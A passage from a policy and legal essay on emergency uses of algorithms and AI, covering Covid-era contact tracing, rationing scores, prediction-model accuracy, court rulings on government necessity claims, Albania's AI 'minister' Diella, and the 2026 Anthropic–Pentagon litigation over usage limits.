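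The government shut the system down in February 2023 and announced that it had deleted the data, except some connected with the murder case, though it kept the means to restart the system in another epidemic. This was a real restoration, and the deletion duty probably helped, because officials didn't have to decide again whether to keep such useful data. It would be harder to do the same with an AI model, because a model trained on patients' records would keep much of what it had learned even after a ministry deleted them.

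### Rationing antibodies by points

Doctors in the United States normally decide which of their patients need a drug, but the states that rationed Covid-19 antibodies gave doctors criteria to follow. Utah gave patients points for age, for being male and for conditions such as diabetes, and two points for being non-white or Hispanic. According to the state's figures, non-white and Hispanic patients were more likely to end up in hospital. In guidance from December 2021, New York told doctors to count being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor.

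Conservative groups threatened to sue, and in January 2022 Utah removed race and ethnicity from its score. Federal judges dismissed challenges to New York's guidance because the people suing couldn't show that it had kept them from getting treatment. The question soon became less urgent because Omicron, the variant then spreading, resisted most of the antibodies, and the FDA stopped their use.

Utah's opponents could read its score, but the Petrie-Flom Center piece notes that later systems are often "black boxes". A machine-learning model could give weight to race without explicitly mentioning it, for instance by using postcodes or gaps in medical records. Nobody would have grounds to object until someone had obtained the rankings and tested them.

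### How well the hurried models worked

Failing to restore a rule does more damage if the system adopted under the exception works poorly. The Covid-19 models are the best evidence of how well such systems are likely to work.

The epidemiologist Laure Wynants led a running review in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, of models that predicted who would catch Covid-19 or become seriously ill. By the final update, her team had assessed 606 attempts to build or test such a model. They rated 545 as having a high risk of bias, meaning that the reported accuracy was probably misleading, and only 29 as having a low risk. The most common fault was too little data, and many researchers also tested their models badly.

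Even the low-bias studies showed how much accuracy a model can lose in a new place. The review used the C index, which is the chance that a model will assign a higher risk to a patient who becomes seriously ill than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In these studies, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 when their developers reported on them, and existing models scored between 0.56 and 0.78 when researchers tested them on other patients.

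Most of the 606 probably never influenced a patient's treatment, but hospitals started using one widely used system early. Epic, an American medical records software company, sold hospitals a "deterioration index" that warned staff when a patient was likely to get worse. Epic had developed it before the pandemic, and many hospitals began using it for Covid-19 patients before anyone had published an independent test of it on such patients.

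Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran one such test on 392 hospital admissions. In 103 of them, the patient went into intensive care, needed a ventilator or died. The index scored 0.79 on the same kind of measure. It identified small groups at very high and very low risk quite well, but missed too many patients who got worse to be a good early warning system.

The index is useful to a doctor who has other information, but it is a poor basis for a decision on its own. This became clear only through testing, and hospitals already using the index did not have to wait for the results. The FDA's deadline for psychiatric software shows one way to deal with this. An emergency approval could end automatically unless the developer had submitted a test on patients with the new disease by a set date.

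### What differs with newer AI

Nearly all these systems were simple by today's standards. Utah's score was a sum of points, and someone could have worked out the English grades in a spreadsheet. A modern AI agent could take over far more of the work around a decision, so a ministry would have more to rebuild if it later stopped using the agent. The ministry could also put the same model to a new use within days, whereas TraceTogether could do little except record who had been near whom. Newer systems may also perform much better than the models built in a hurry in 2020, which would give a government a better reason to keep them.

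Some of what happened in 2020 had little to do with how advanced the software was. English pupils got their grades on the same morning, and many could find out what their teachers had estimated, so hundreds of thousands had the same complaint at once. Patients whom an AI system ranked too low for the antiviral would learn of it separately, most would have no second opinion to compare the ranking with, and many would be too ill to protest.

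The government could drop the exam algorithm in four days because teachers had already submitted a grade for every pupil. A health ministry could fall back on doctors only if some of them had kept making these decisions themselves. It could have a few hospitals allocate the drug without the system throughout the epidemic. If the system made better decisions than doctors, some patients at those hospitals would die who might have lived elsewhere, and the ministry would have to defend that to their families. But some doctors would stay practised at allocating the drug, and the ministry could show parliament a current comparison of the doctors and the system when the exception came up for renewal.

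## Whether courts enforce limits when a government pleads necessity

If parliament refused to renew the exception, the health ministry might keep letting the AI system allocate the drug, arguing that patients would otherwise die. Somebody would then have to take the ministry to court. Judges have almost never ruled on such a claim about AI, but they have long ruled on similar claims about wars, strikes and epidemics.

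### American presidents in court

In 1942 the US Army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to leave the West Coast, and the government held them in camps. Fred Korematsu refused to go, and in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. The majority accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

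Government lawyers had seen intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims about spying, but they didn't tell the Court. Researchers found the documents decades later, and a federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983. In 2018 the Supreme Court called its old ruling "gravely wrong" in the same decision that upheld Donald Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, which he had also justified on security grounds.

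On the day of the Korematsu ruling, the Court also ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whose loyalty the government didn't dispute. It held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised officials to detain loyal citizens in the camps. Across the two cases, the Court deferred to the army's assessment of the danger but was willing to review whether officials had been given the power they were using.

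That question also decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that a shortage of steel would endanger soldiers. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it. The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, and he returned the mills the same day. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

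In 2025 Trump declared drug smuggling and trade deficits national emergencies and imposed tariffs on most of the world. He relied on a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that regulating imports under this law doesn't include taxing them. The Court didn't decide whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was really an emergency. By the time of the ruling, the government had collected more than $130 billion. Trump announced a 10% tariff the same day under a different law, which allows such a tariff for up to 150 days.

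Presidents have sometimes ignored judges. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the right to challenge a detention in court, and Abraham Lincoln went on detaining people. But Truman and Trump both gave up the power they had claimed, which counts against the view that law can't bind a president in a crisis. (A trade deficit is admittedly a gentle test of that view.)

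Famous cases are a poor sample. A broader study, *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005) by Lee Epstein and three colleagues, compared the Court's decisions on rights in war and peace from 1941 to 2001. It found that in wartime the Court became less favourable to rights in cases unrelated to the war, but it found no such shift in cases about the war itself. The study suggests that in war cases the judges focus on whether the president and Congress acted together, and mostly avoid weighing the right against the danger. This explanation fits Endo's case and Truman's.

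### Phone tracking and drones in the pandemic

In March 2020 the Israeli government let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, use phone data it normally collected for counterterrorism to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The government relied first on emergency regulations, then on a vague clause in the service's statute that allows extra tasks for important national security purposes.

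On 26 April, the High Court of Justice ruled that the clause could cover an epidemic at first, when the danger was severe and immediate, but not indefinitely. To continue the tracking, the government had to start passing a law within days. The court also required stronger protection for journalists, whose contacts might include confidential sources.

Parliament passed the law in July, so the government's defeat at first gave the tracking a firmer legal basis. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to infected people who wouldn't cooperate with contact tracers. By then Israel had far more human tracers and was vaccinating quickly, which made it easier for judges to call the tracking disproportionate.

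A French case involved a simpler technology, a camera drone that the Paris police flew over the city from 18 March 2020 to look for people breaking the lockdown. Two campaign groups, La Quadrature du Net and the Human Rights League, challenged the flights, lost in a lower court and appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The police said the drone flew too high to identify anyone and that they kept no recordings.

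The Council of State found that the drone could collect personal data, because it had a zoom and could fly lower, and that no decree authorised this. On 18 May, a week after the lockdown ended, the court ordered the police to stop using the drone until the government either issued such a decree, after consulting the data protection regulator, or fitted equipment that made identification impossible.

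The police resumed using drones to watch protests after adding software that blurred people. The Council of State stopped that too, in December, because the original images reached the police before the software blurred them. Parliament authorised police drones in 2022, with conditions.

Both governments more or less obeyed the rulings, and their parliaments later gave them much of what they wanted. The courts therefore did more to protect the legislature's right to decide than to protect people from surveillance. This suggests that judges could stop a minister from ignoring a ban on AI triage, but probably would not stop parliament from lifting it.

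### Albania's AI minister

The Albanian case shows how a court can state a limit on AI and still decline to enforce it, though the case did not involve an emergency. Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant on the government's online portal, helping people obtain official documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it the minister in charge of public procurement and promised that it would free public tenders from corruption.

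Two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and the other his cabinet, made Rama responsible for Diella. Thirty-nine deputies from the opposition Democratic Party challenged those parts of the decrees. According to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the deputies argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry and giving the prime minister duties that appear in neither the constitution nor any law. They also argued that the president had bypassed the constitutional rules for appointing ministers.

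Albania's Constitutional Court ruled on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court called the case unprecedented and stressed that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. That would be a very broad fixed limit if a court enforced it, but the majority rejected the case without annulling anything.

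The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. The deputies had asked for abstract review, in which the court examines a general rule without waiting for it to affect anyone. The court held that the decrees weren't general rules, because they addressed one named person, the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures by themselves. The deputies' complaint that the president had intruded on other institutions might have counted as a dispute over constitutional powers. But according to JavaNews.al, they had no standing to bring such a dispute, because they hadn't identified a power of their own that anyone had infringed.

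The court also refused to apply the rules on who may be a minister. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes passages in which the court describes Diella as a program without legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on eligibility and conflicts of office don't apply to it. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility. The court describes it as a tool for processing data in procurement and tenders. The public broadcaster's headline on the ruling, in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (Aleksi, 2026), adds that Diella exercises no public functions and that creating the platform was within the prime minister's powers.

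The court's reasoning is somewhat circular. The deputies objected that a program can't be a minister, and the court answered that the rules for ministers don't apply because it is a program. This answer makes sense only if the title of minister has no legal effect, as the majority seems to have thought. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi disagreed and would have struck down the provisions.

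The reasoning could still help a later challenger. If Diella only processes data, it has no authority to choose who wins a contract. A road builder that lost a tender could argue that nobody with legal power had made the decision if it could show that officials had simply adopted Diella's ranking. The builder would also have a concrete loss of its own to complain about. But its claim would be hard to prove, because the award would carry an official's signature.

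### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The most important case so far about limits on government AI arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

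The company argued that it knew how its models failed. It didn't think Claude could reliably carry out lethal attacks on its own, where a mistake might be catastrophic. It also said that AI made possible surveillance of Americans that existing law was never written to address, so requiring use to be "lawful" was not much of a safeguard. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

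The Pentagon argued that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would not have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad made Michael doubt whether the software would keep working when soldiers needed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

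An army can reasonably worry about depending on a supplier that disapproves of some of its missions. It would ordinarily buy from someone else, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could do so.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad powers over companies whose products the country needs for its defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

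Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws. Different courts review designations under each law, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

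### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government argued that the dispute was about a contract term and that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was unconvinced because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public, and in the four-page memo justifying the designation, the government complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

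She also tested the memo's security claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Its lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that this was true of any company's AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that at a hearing in July they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't assess them the way it assesses hardware.

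Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she concluded from the government's conduct that it didn't believe its own account of the danger. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation, since the situation was not urgent. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with the company.

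The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whereas the law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. On this reading, openly building a restriction into a product can be a supply chain risk even if the company means well.

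The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the difference in wording only partly explains the different rulings, because the two courts also disagreed about free speech and urgency. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It also held that urgency justified hearing the company afterwards, and that the delay hadn't hurt Anthropic because it later made its arguments to the Pentagon and didn't succeed.

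Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Her interpretation seems more natural for a law about sabotage, though the majority has a point about new versions, since an AI supplier keeps influencing its product in a way that a rifle maker doesn't. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

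On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has overturned pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August. The Washington designation remains in force for now, so Anthropic is still excluded from the Pentagon's systems despite winning its case in California.

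Neither court decided whether the American government may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and Lin notes that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic won in San Francisco because officials had retaliated against its speech and ignored a statute. If the Pentagon had quietly cancelled the contract and bought another model, Anthropic would probably have had no case, and the limits would have ended with the contract. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement. No court has ruled on the Defense Production Act threat, so it is unclear whether a government can use that law to remove a supplier's restrictions.

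### Reaching a judge in time

A ruling against the ministry would help patients only if it came before the drug ran out, which takes ten weeks in the example used so far.

| Measure | Time until the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Japanese Americans, 1942 | 2 years and 7 months | Government won |
| Seizure of steel mills, 1952 | 55 days | Government lost |
| Phone tracking in Israel, 2020 | 40 days | Government needed a new law |
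| Police drones in Paris, 2020 | 61 days | Government lost |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025 | About a year | Government lost |
| Albania's AI minister, 2025 | Nearly 13 months | Court rejected the case |
| Anthropic in San Francisco, 2026 | 27 days (temporary order), 6 months (final) | Government lost |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | Nearly 7 months | Government won |

In four of the eight cases, a court issued an order within ten weeks, which is faster than courts' reputation suggests, but most of these were exceptional cases with well-prepared lawyers. A court can also act early by suspending a measure until it has heard the full argument, as Lin did. The D.C. Circuit refused to in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's explanation, which weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing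 how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict". If a judge were asked to suspend AI triage, the ministry would say that 20 more patients a week would die without it, and few judges would take that risk before seeing the evidence.

Even a fast court can hear a case only if the person bringing it is entitled to sue. Anthropic clearly was, because the designation named it, but the people Anthropic's limits were meant to protect might not have been. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't prove that the government would intercept their calls, which the programme's secrecy made nearly impossible to prove. An American under secret AI surveillance would face the same obstacle, and so, to a lesser degree, would a patient who didn't know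 how the ministry's system had ranked her. The challengers to New York's antibody guidance failed for a similar reason.

French and Israeli courts are more generous about who can sue. They heard cases from campaign groups without requiring them to show that a drone or a security officer had followed one of their members. A legislature could allow similar cases about AI by giving a patients' association or an ombudsman the right to sue.

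Evidence matters as much as access. In Korematsu, the judges relied on an army report while government lawyers withheld documents that undermined it. Lin had the Pentagon's entire record, which the government filed publicly, and could see how little it contained. AI makes this harder because the government may not understand the system either. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" during the argument in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In that case, the model's opacity was a reason to trust the Pentagon, which wanted to stop using the model. If a ministry wants to use an opaque model on patients, the opacity should make judges less trusting, though the ministry could still argue that judges lack the knowledge to second-guess its experts.

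Judges who want to defer to the government, as Posner and Vermeule recommend, can do so more easily when the law is vague. If a statute requires "appropriate" human oversight, a court can easily accept whatever the ministry thought appropriate in an epidemic. If the statute requires a doctor to decide each case, a judge can ask for the doctor's name and how long she spent on the file, without having to decide how dangerous the virus is. Truman lost the steel seizure case partly because Congress had made its position so clear.

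Legislators could also decide in advance what happens while a case is pending. For example, the statute could let the system keep running for a fixed number of days after someone sues, provided the ministry immediately gives the court its rankings and death records. The judge would then have some evidence before deciding whether to stop the system, and the ministry couldn't win simply by waiting until the drug ran out.
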